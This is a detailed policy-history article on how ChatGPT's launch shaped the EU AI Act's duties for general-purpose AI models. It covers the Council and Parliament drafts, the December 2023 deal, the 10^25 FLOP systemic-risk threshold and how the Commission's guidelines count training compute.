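# How ChatGPT changed the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models

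## The AI Act before ChatGPT, 2021 to 2022

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is a European Union law on the development, sale and use of artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in April 2021, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT between those dates, on 30 November 2022.

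The 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI. The 2024 Act also puts duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform many distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The strictest duties apply to the makers of the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than a set amount of computation. Accounts of the negotiations differ on how much of this change ChatGPT caused. Legislators had been arguing about general-purpose AI for more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and their drafts from that time are the best evidence of what they would have done without it.

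### Grading uses by risk

The Commission started from the idea that the same technology can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. Its press release of 21 April 2021, *Europe fit for the Digital Age*, describes four levels of risk. The Commission wanted to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by governments. The next level, high-risk uses, included sorting CVs for recruiters, scoring exams and rating people's credit. The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market, would have to assess and reduce its risks, use good data, keep logs and technical documentation, inform users, provide for human oversight, and make the system robust, secure and accurate. For chatbots, which counted as limited risk, the only requirement was that users know they were dealing with a machine. The Commission proposed no new rules for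 minimal-risk systems, which included spam filters and the great majority of other AI systems.

A system's place on this scale depends on what it is for. The proposal therefore relied on a system's "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defined as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This works well for a CV sorter but badly for GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose that OpenAI released in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) explains the mismatch as path dependence. The Commission had settled on its approach in a White Paper of February 2020, which judged risk by sector and intended use, and it kept that approach although the technology had moved on.

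Suppose a start-up adapts a general language model to rank job applicants. The finished product is clearly high-risk. Its accuracy and biases depend largely on how another company trained the model, and that company may never have mentioned recruitment. The start-up has the legal duties but may lack the means to fulfil them.

The example depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model, such as GPT-4, is the trained core that turns inputs into outputs. A system is the product around it, with an interface and other software. ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI has run on several of its GPT models. The final Act defines the two separately, in Articles 3(63) and 3(66). The Council's drafts of 2021 and 2022 used only the term "general purpose AI systems", even for a bare pre-trained model.

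Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so legislators eventually used it as a stand-in for capability.

### From proposal to law

Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council must both agree on it. Voters elect the Parliament, while ministers represent the 27 national governments in the Council. Each first settles its own position. Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and the Parliament and the Council vote on the result.

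EU countries take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and the chair, known as the presidency, drafts the compromises. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), sent to ministers on 25 November 2022, records that discussion of the AI Act began under Portugal in spring 2021. Slovenia, France and Czechia then each wrote part of the text, working through a group of national telecommunications officials. In the Parliament, the committees for the internal market and for civil liberties jointly led the work, and their rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, presented a draft report in April 2022.

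The Council adopted its position, which it calls a general approach, on 6 December 2022. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) dates the Parliament's position to 14 June 2023, the political deal that ended the trilogue to 8 December 2023, and the approval of the final text to 13 March 2024 in the Parliament and 21 May 2024 in the Council.

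### Policy windows and what opens them

In a 1984 book, the American political scientist John Kingdon gave an influential explanation of why laws change when they do. In his account, problems, proposed solutions and the political mood develop largely independently. Specialists work on their favoured solutions for years, often with little attention from politicians. Occasionally a problem, a ready solution and political will coincide, and for a short time a law can change. Kingdon called this a policy window.

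Kingdon described several ways a problem can open a policy window, including indicators and focusing events. An indicator is a measurement that shows a problem growing, such as a rising count of road deaths. A focusing event is sudden and visible, and the usual examples are disasters such as plane crashes and oil spills. In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) apply Kingdon's framework to generative AI and call the launch and rapid spread of ChatGPT a focusing event, although they study the growing influence of large technology companies, not the AI Act.

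If that is right, ChatGPT's launch was an unusual focusing event. A disaster creates a case for legislation because people have been hurt and the public wants to know how to prevent the next one. ChatGPT's launch harmed few people, and there was no accident to investigate. But it was widely used, with an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to Gstrein and colleagues. Politicians could also try the technology themselves, and Kingdon included policymakers' personal experience among the things that can draw attention to a problem. Still, a demonstration of what a product can do does not establish which harm the law should prevent, so legislators would have to infer the danger from the product's capabilities.

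Kingdon's framework also suggests looking for solutions that were already lying around when the window opened. On general-purpose AI there were several.

### Early warnings and the Slovenian text

In August 2021, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, researchers from Cambridge and Valencia, responded to the Commission's public consultation with *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (2021). They generally supported the proposal but expected companies to tailor tools such as GPT-3 and MuZero, a system from the British laboratory DeepMind, to legal or medical decisions. They warned that the proposal did not make clear whether the original provider or the downstream company had to meet the requirements, which could create loopholes. They urged the Commission to deal with the matter "before these systems become more dominant in the market".

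They also criticized the list of high-risk uses because the Commission could add to it only within eight fixed areas. A digital assistant that gave financial, legal or medical advice did not seem to fall under any of them.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from advanced technology, had submitted its own position paper on 4 August. It wanted providers to assess all the risks of a system instead of classifying the system by a single use. The institute's *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (Eryk, 2021) gave the example of an AI that assesses students. The proposed Act would regulate the assessment, but not the biased recommendations the same AI might make in teaching materials.

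Slovenia's presidency favoured the developers in its proposal for who had to comply. Its draft of 29 November 2021, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added Article 52a on general-purpose AI and an explanatory recital, 70a. Under the draft, a general-purpose system had no intended purpose in the legal sense, so selling or using one did not by itself trigger any requirement. Whoever put the system to a regulated use, or built it into a regulated product, became the provider and took on the duties. In the recruitment example, the start-up would have had all of these duties. Under the recital, the original developer should cooperate "as appropriate", but recitals are not legally binding.

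*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) presents the Slovenian draft as an early hint that general-purpose AI (GPAI) might need its own treatment. Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, took part in the debate. His description is accurate but generous, because the special treatment in the draft amounts to an exemption. Open Future, a European think tank, titled its 2021 note on the draft *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*.

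The Slovenian rule had some merit, because it fitted a law about uses and the company that chooses a use knows the setting in which the system will operate. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) objected that small European firms would have to certify systems they had not built and could not inspect, which might be technically impossible. A flaw in one general-purpose system could also spread to every product built on it, and the institute pointed to research that had found anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. It proposed treating the original developers as providers and requiring them to undergo an outside assessment before they sold anything.

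### The French and Czech texts

The French presidency reversed the Slovenian position in its draft of 13 May 2022. *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (Council of the EU, 2022) deleted Article 52a and added Articles 4a to 4c, which put duties directly on the provider of any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one.

France took only some of the duties from the high-risk list. Providers would have to manage risks, govern their data, write technical documentation, give users instructions, and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. France left out automatic logging and human oversight, which are hard to arrange without knowing the final product. Providers would check their own compliance, although the Future of Life Institute had wanted an outside assessor. They would also keep their documentation for ten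 years and give downstream companies the information needed for their own compliance.

The French rules had two exceptions. Article 55a exempted small and medium-sized enterprises, and Article 4c exempted any provider that explicitly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. The scope of the second exception is hard to judge. Read generously, it would have let a developer avoid the rules with one sentence in its terms of use, but a strict reading would have given little help to the maker of a popular language model, who has good reason to expect that someone will use it for a high-risk purpose such as ranking job applicants.

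The Czech presidency took over in July 2022 and kept the French structure, including the exception for excluded uses, but changed the duties and when they would apply. Under the Czech version of Article 4b, general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses had to meet the whole chapter of high-risk requirements, including logging and human oversight. Before these requirements applied, the Commission would have to "specify and adapt" them through implementing acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under the control of a committee of member states. It would have to do so within 18 months of the law's entry into force, after a consultation and an impact assessment.

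The Czech text was stricter on paper than the French one, but providers could not have learned from it what they would have to do. Even the Council's own documents were not quite consistent on this point. The cover note sent to ministers mentions "certain requirements", while the article refers to the entire chapter. The note justifies the delay on the ground that member states would keep the final say on how the rules applied.

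The delay drew criticism from outside the Council. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected that a question with such consequences for companies should be settled in the legislative process, not by the EU's administration. Civil society groups, on the opposite side of the debate, also wanted more certainty. In an October open letter, which Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) reproduces in part, ten organisations asked for binding duties that providers would have to meet before their systems reached the market, arguing that these providers were a handful of companies with ample resources. Mozilla (2022), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, pointed out that the proposed definitions covered more than GPT-3 and similar models, which were the focus of the debate. Because the definitions mentioned image and speech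 recognition, they would also cover ordinary object-detection tools that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had long sold as cloud services.

ChatGPT could not have caused any of this, because it came too late. The fourth Czech draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), dated 19 October, already relied on implementing acts six weeks before ChatGPT's launch. On 18 November the member states' ambassadors agreed unanimously to send the final text to ministers without changes. OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days later, and the ministers adopted their general approach six days after that.

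The Council's members saw in 2021 that the Act had a significant gap on general-purpose AI. They first resolved it in favour of the developers, then changed their minds. Boine and Rolnick write that European policymakers noticed the gap after ChatGPT's release and then decided to add provisions on general-purpose AI, but for the Council this is wrong by a year.

The Council's text still differed from the 2024 law. Its articles on general-purpose AI covered a system because someone might put it to a high-risk use, regardless of how capable it was. They had no stricter tier for the most advanced models and did not mention training compute. In 2021, Clarke and colleagues had suggested that the EU's public database of AI systems might one day record the computational resources behind each system, but only for information, without attaching duties to the figure.

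By December 2022, the Council had fixed its position and put off the details, but the Parliament had not yet settled its own position. Its lead committees planned to vote in the first quarter of 2023, which left them time to react to ChatGPT and eventually to write a separate article on what they called foundation models, which are trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

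## How ChatGPT changed the negotiations in 2023

In February 2023, Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two rapporteurs, told Reuters that generative AI (AI such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or other content) was "not going to be covered" in depth. By the end of April, he had helped write an article of the law about it. In *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, Coulter and Mukherjee reconstruct how this happened from interviews with four legislators and two other people close to the talks.

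### From a high-risk label to a separate article

Tudorache and Benifei did propose a smaller change around the time of that remark. They wanted to class AI systems that produce complex text without human oversight, such as ChatGPT, as high-risk. According to The European Conservative, a political magazine, they made the proposal in February to limit disinformation campaigns. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP) from the centre-right European People's Party, replied that it "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". *Byte by byte*, a 2023 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, records the exchange.

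Voss had a point, because the high-risk list was a list of uses and the rapporteurs were trying to add a technology to it. OpenAI would have had the same duties as a company that sells software for screening job applicants, even for harmless uses of ChatGPT such as drafting a birthday speech.

On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, the rapporteurs presented a broader plan for general-purpose AI. According to *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023), its main demands included external audits of a system's performance, predictability, safety and interpretability. Providers would also have to document the risks they could not remove and check their training data for biases.

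Pressure grew over the following weeks. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT over a privacy breach. MEPs then postponed a committee vote planned for 26 April. Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* attributes the delay to the arrival of such systems.

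On 17 April the dozen MEPs drafting the Act published a letter agreeing with parts of the pause letter and asking world leaders to hold a summit. The same day, Tudorache and Benifei proposed that companies disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. Voss had found the high-risk label excessive, but on copyright he wanted to go further and make companies ask rights holders for permission first. His colleagues rejected this as too restrictive. The group had a text within 11 days, and Tudorache told Reuters he was "positively surprised" at how easily they had agreed.

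The two lead committees approved the text on 11 May. The full Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) records.

### What Article 28b required

The new Article 28b applied to providers of foundation models, a term that researchers at Stanford University had introduced in 2021. MEPs added to the usual definition that a model must be designed for "generality of output". Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington, called Article 28b perhaps the most significant change from the Commission's and the Council's drafts.

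Under the text that the European Parliament adopted, a provider had to meet these duties before putting a foundation model on the market:

- identify and reduce the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, to democracy and the rule of law, or to the environment, and document those that remained;
- use only datasets under appropriate governance, with checks for bias and for the suitability of the sources;
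- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life;
- measure the model's energy consumption and, once technical standards existed, reduce it;
- write documentation and instructions that would let downstream companies meet their own duties, and keep the documentation for ten years;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

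Providers of generative models also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine, build in safeguards against generating illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

Article 28b covered a model however it was used, even if the provider released it under an open-source licence, whereas the duties in the Council's December 2022 text depended on possible high-risk uses. MEPs also wrote the duties into the law instead of leaving them to the Commission.

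The tiers in the Parliament's scheme depended on the type of model, and greater capability did not yet trigger stricter rules. The same basic duties applied to a small foundation model as to GPT-4, and more duties applied to a weak image generator than to a powerful non-generative model.

They had also softened the March plan by making the external audits that Meyer described only an example of an appropriate method, in the phrase "such as model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts". A provider could therefore argue that its own tests were appropriate too.

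### What legislators and lobbyists said

According to Tudorache, legislators had been unsure how to deal with general-purpose AI, or whether they needed to. "Then ChatGPT kind of boom, exploded," he told the AP news agency in May 2023, and any remaining doubt about the need for rules quickly vanished. In an interview for Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023), he said the Council had thought the previous autumn that it was too early to regulate models like ChatGPT, and he guessed that several governments had since changed their minds. His account was a little unfair to the Council, which had already agreed on duties in principle.

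Two German MEPs used ChatGPT to draft speeches they gave in the Parliament, arguing for reining in the technology (Volpicelli, 2023, *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had given her a presentation on what ChatGPT could do. The group describes such presentations as a recurring feature of OpenAI's lobby meetings. OpenAI assured her that it was doing all it could to make its AI safe, and asked for "flexibility".

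The campaign group counted lobby meetings using data that the transparency project Parltrack collected on 12 October 2023. By then, MEPs had registered 277 meetings on AI that year. Of these, 185 were with companies and trade associations, and only about one in ten was with civil society. March was the busiest month, with 67 meetings. OpenAI had seven meetings, four of them in March.

These figures cover only the meetings that MEPs registered. The group identified them by searching for "artificial intelligence" and similar terms, so some may have had little to do with foundation models. The data are good evidence that companies had more access than their critics, but much weaker evidence that this access changed the outcome. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that lobbying moved the Parliament away from the high-risk label. The timing is consistent with that claim, although Voss's objection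 was persuasive on its own merits. Microsoft had asked the Commission in March to regulate the risk of applications "and not \[...\] the technology", and OpenAI had argued the same before ChatGPT's release, but the Parliament rejected that position in Article 28b.

Other lobbyists wanted stricter rules. In its position on the trilogue, the Future of Life Institute (2023) praised the Parliament for giving most of the responsibility to the builders of general-purpose systems. It compared AI to commercial aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 under heavy regulation while traffic kept growing.

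### France, Germany and Italy object

By October the trilogue negotiators were discussing a different kind of tier, for "very capable foundation models" with abilities beyond the state of the art that people might not yet fully understand. Microsoft wanted the Act to cover only the most capable models, while Google wanted to drop the upper tier, which it likened to inspecting how a car is made instead of crash-testing it.

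The negotiators came close to a deal on 24 October, according to a chronology by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The Parliament gave up its demand for the same basic rules for all foundation models, and the strictest duties would apply to the most powerful ones. The two sides still disagreed on who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do so within 18 months of the law's entry into force, but the Parliament thought the decision too important to leave out of the Act.

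At a Council working group meeting on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. The Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. In a joint paper later that month, the three governments opposed "un-tested norms" and a two-tier approach, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead (Germany, France and Italy, 2023). Developers would have to publish model cards, which are short documents describing a model, but would face no sanctions at first.

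France, Germany and Italy argued on principle that the Act should regulate uses of AI, as the Commission had originally proposed. They also worried that binding rules would hold back two young companies, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, as they tried to catch up with American competitors. The three governments objected even to rules that fell only on the largest, mostly American, providers, because they feared that customers would then trust the smaller European ones less, as The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains.

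France's position is the most surprising of the three, because its own presidency had drafted duties for general-purpose systems in 2022. Those duties depended on possible high-risk uses, so France had not reversed itself completely. It also now had a domestic AI company to protect. Mistral, founded in May 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks, and a former French digital minister, Cédric O, was one of its advisers. The boom that followed ChatGPT therefore strengthened the opposition to regulation as well as the demand for it.

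The paper angered many in the Parliament. One MEP told Politico that it was "a declaration of war", GZERO Media reported.

### The December agreement

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. It dropped the term "foundation model" in favour of "general-purpose AI model", kept two tiers, and proposed to use computing power as the initial measure of which models posed a systemic risk. Providers could follow codes of practice to show that they complied. Nine days later Spain, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU, sent the member states' ambassadors a version with "only very limited obligations" for general-purpose models. It also proposed an AI Office within the Commission to supervise them.

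The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after a final session that lasted 36 hours, according to Gstrein and colleagues. *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) lists its terms. All providers of general-purpose models would have to document how they trained them, summarize the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright, with an exemption for free and open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents, maintain adequate cybersecurity and run adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Experts thought that only GPT-4 would automatically be classed as a model with systemic risk.

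The three governments won a larger role for codes and lighter duties for most models, but they failed to prevent the two tiers or binding rules. The Parliament kept its requirement for a copyright summary and got a threshold written into the Act. It gave up the general duty to reduce risks, which was kept only for models in the upper tier.

The table compares the texts before and after ChatGPT's launch could have influenced them.

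| | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | General-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses | All foundation models | All general-purpose models |
| Stricter tier | None | Generative models | Models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above a level of training compute |
| Main duties | High-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt later | Risk reduction, data governance, testing, documentation | Documentation and copyright for all; testing, risk reduction and incident reports in the upper tier |
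| Supervisor | National authorities | National authorities | AI Office |

The Council's text already included the idea that the original developer should have duties. After ChatGPT's launch, legislators added rules that apply to a model regardless of its use, copyright duties, a tier based on capability and a central supervisor.

### How much of this did ChatGPT cause?

A common interpretation is that ChatGPT exposed a law that was already obsolete. A *New York Times* report in the Deccan Herald in December 2023 said the chatbot had "blindsided" EU policymakers, and quoted Tudorache calling it proof of a "blind spot". Uuk rejects this account, writing that ChatGPT did not reveal the problem for the first time but "made it politically impossible to ignore". He has an interest here, since he and his institute had lobbied for these rules.

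The Council's drafts show that Uuk is right about who knew what. Others had warned the EU too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who advised the Commission on the original proposal, told the *New York Times* that he had returned a draft with 20 pages of comments because anything missing from the list of high-risk uses would not count. But governments had been postponing the details more than ignoring the problem, and ChatGPT made the Council's delay harder to defend. Its effect on the Parliament was probably larger, judging by Tudorache's February remark. However, the *New York Times* reports that Tudorache had argued for covering general-purpose models before ChatGPT's launch. That is hard to reconcile with his remark unless he had wanted only brief rules or had given up on winning them.

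Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the narratives in European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024, including which actors appear as heroes or beneficiaries and what the documents present as the right response to AI. These narratives stayed largely the same after ChatGPT's release, according to CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from Goldmann's research institute. Throughout the period, the Parliament portrayed AI as something that coordinated regulation could govern effectively. This continuity seems at first to count against any large effect from ChatGPT.

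That finding is compatible with a large change in the legal text. A parliament that already believes in regulating AI can respond to a new product by writing more rules, without changing its narrative about AI. The risks under discussion can also change while the narrative stays stable. In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) combined computational text analysis with close reading of EU policy documents and media articles, and found an emphasis on cybersecurity, unequal access to computing resources and risks that occur at scale. Goldmann and Plümer's result makes it unlikely that ChatGPT persuaded the Parliament that AI needed regulation, and more likely that it changed what MEPs thought they had to regulate.

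### Capability and the other causes

ChatGPT's capabilities alone probably did not open the policy window, since legislators did not move soon after its release. In February, when the chatbot had been public for more than two months and was already in mass use, Tudorache still expected to leave generative AI largely aside. GPT-3 had been able to write fluent text for years, but most politicians had not seen the subject as urgent. ChatGPT ran on a better model and also gave the public a free and simple way to use it.

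Reported harms influenced the negotiations mostly by drawing attention. Italy banned ChatGPT on privacy grounds, but Article 28b contained no specific duty on personal data, which EU law already protected. Getty Images had sued over the use of its photographs to train an image generator, and MEPs did address such copyright complaints, through a disclosure duty that has little to do with how capable a model is.

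The public warnings had a more direct effect, since the MEPs' letter of 17 April was partly an answer to the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute, Uuk's employer, had organized the pause letter and so helped create the political pressure he describes. Opponents of the new rules also thought that alarm was driving events. DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, complained that fear over "a small subset of applications" had led to demands for restrictive EU legislation.

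It also mattered that the Parliament already had a bill in front of it. The Commission had proposed it two years earlier, the Council had finished its text, and the Parliament's committees needed only to postpone a vote by two weeks to respond to ChatGPT. American politicians saw the same product and heard many of the same warnings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met more than 100 members of Congress in the first half of 2023, and legislators filled briefings that had once drawn a few aides. By December, Congress had passed no AI law in response. The United States differs from the EU in many other ways, so the comparison proves little by itself.

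## The compute threshold and the Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025

The December 2023 deal split general-purpose AI models into two tiers. The final Act calls those in the upper tier general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as a risk specific to these capabilities that can spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a European Commission Q&A, gives the examples that a model could make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, or that people could lose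 control of a model that acts autonomously.

### The presumption and the power to designate

A provider cannot test a model before training it, and experts disagree on how to measure the capabilities of a finished one. Article 51(2) therefore uses training compute as evidence of capability. If a provider used more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning it stands unless the provider shows that it is wrong. A model trained with less compute can still belong in the upper tier.

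The definition changes with the state of the art because it compares each model with the most advanced ones, but the compute threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts, which amend specified parts of a law without a full legislative procedure, to change the threshold or add other indicators "when necessary". The Commission must therefore update the threshold when necessary, but it decides when that is. According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), it had not committed to an update by April 2026.

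The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's number of parameters, its results in capability evaluations, the tools it can use and its reach. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December deal, notes that legislators presumed a high impact once a model was available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A popular model of middling ability could therefore fall into the upper tier. This partly addresses the Future of Life Institute's 2022 warning that a flaw in one general-purpose system could spread to every product built on it.

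### Notifying the Commission and contesting the label

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, ask providers to estimate their compute before they start the main training run. Notification may therefore come well before there is a finished model to examine.

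When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not complete, to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will not accept safety measures as grounds for an exemption, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing.

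The provider must comply with the upper-tier duties while it waits for the Commission's decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end then, but the provider must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially. If the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

Kutterer compares this procedure to the one in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, and suggests that legislators included it because they knew little about the risks specific to highly capable models. The procedure may matter more as the technology advances. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier in 2023, but several years later, the provider of a similar model could reasonably argue that the model is far behind the frontier. If many providers can make that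 argument, such cases will no longer be exceptional.

### Why 10^25?

Compute entered the negotiations late. According to Kutterer, the negotiators debated values from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, a 100,000-fold range. Kutterer traces the general idea of a compute threshold to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and points to a prominent paper of July 2023 that gave 10^26 as an example of a simple threshold for dangerous capabilities. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) records that a compromise text contained the figure of 10^25 by 7 December, the day before the deal.

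After the deal, the Commission told journalists that the 10^25 threshold was meant to cover the frontier models of the time, but that legislators had not discussed whether GPT-4 or Google's Gemini met it. TechCrunch reported this in *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, which covered the same briefing, called it "completely unclear" whom the strictest rules were intended for.

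Outsiders had to guess which models exceeded the threshold. The day after the deal, Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, wrote that the threshold was too high and that, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it (Hacker, 2023).

None of these accounts explains why the negotiators chose 10^25 over 10^24 or 10^26, or links the figure to a particular danger. The most likely explanation is that they drew the line just below the largest models of late 2023. That suits a definition based on the most advanced models, but Recital 111 of the Act says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Being among the largest models of its year is some evidence of a model's capability, but only indirect evidence of the harm it could do.

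### Counting the operations

The Commission's guidelines give a simple approximation for some large language models of the "dense" type, which use the whole model to process every piece of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to correct it.

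Take a dense model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, and another with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

- 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP
- 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The Act presumes that the 405-billion-parameter model has high-impact capabilities because its training used almost four times the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The presumption does not cover the 70-billion-parameter model, whose training used 63% of the threshold. Its developer would need to train it on about 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

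Providers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. In one example, the Commission assumes a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, used at half capacity. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks. The estimate need only be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement, so a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP may actually have exceeded the threshold.

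The formula covers only the main training. Providers must add the compute for later fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including data they discard. They may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a parent model used for distillation, which means training one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. Excluding the parent model's training weakens the link between compute and capability, because a distilled model can have much of its parent's ability with a far lower FLOP count.

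### Which models and companies the rules cover

The Commission also uses compute to decide which models are general-purpose. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks, but sets no numerical threshold. Under the guidelines, a model normally qualifies if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

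The Commission's consultation paper had proposed 10^22 FLOP, as a comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows. The Commission raised the figure after removing several models from its reference list because academics or non-profit groups had trained them only for research. It based the final figure on eight unnamed models with roughly one billion parameters, a size that the Act's recitals treat as a sign of generality. Training each model took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

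The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if it took less than 10^23. The 10^23 threshold also has less legal force than the 10^25 threshold, because the latter is in the Act and the former is only in the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind providers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

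Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model above, this would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A start-up that adapts such a model to rank job applicants would use a tiny fraction of that, so it would not have the duties of a model provider, although it would still be the provider of a high-risk system. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that a Commission spokesperson said companies making small changes "should not be unduly burdened".

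If the company cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Anyone who exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the duties that apply to such models. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently large enough, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

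### What providers have to do

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The table follows the European Commission's summary.

| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Open-source models without systemic risk | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
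| Information for downstream companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

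The open-source exemption applies only if the provider publishes the model's parameters and lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model free of charge. A research-only licence does not qualify, and neither does one that requires extra permission once a product has a certain number of users.

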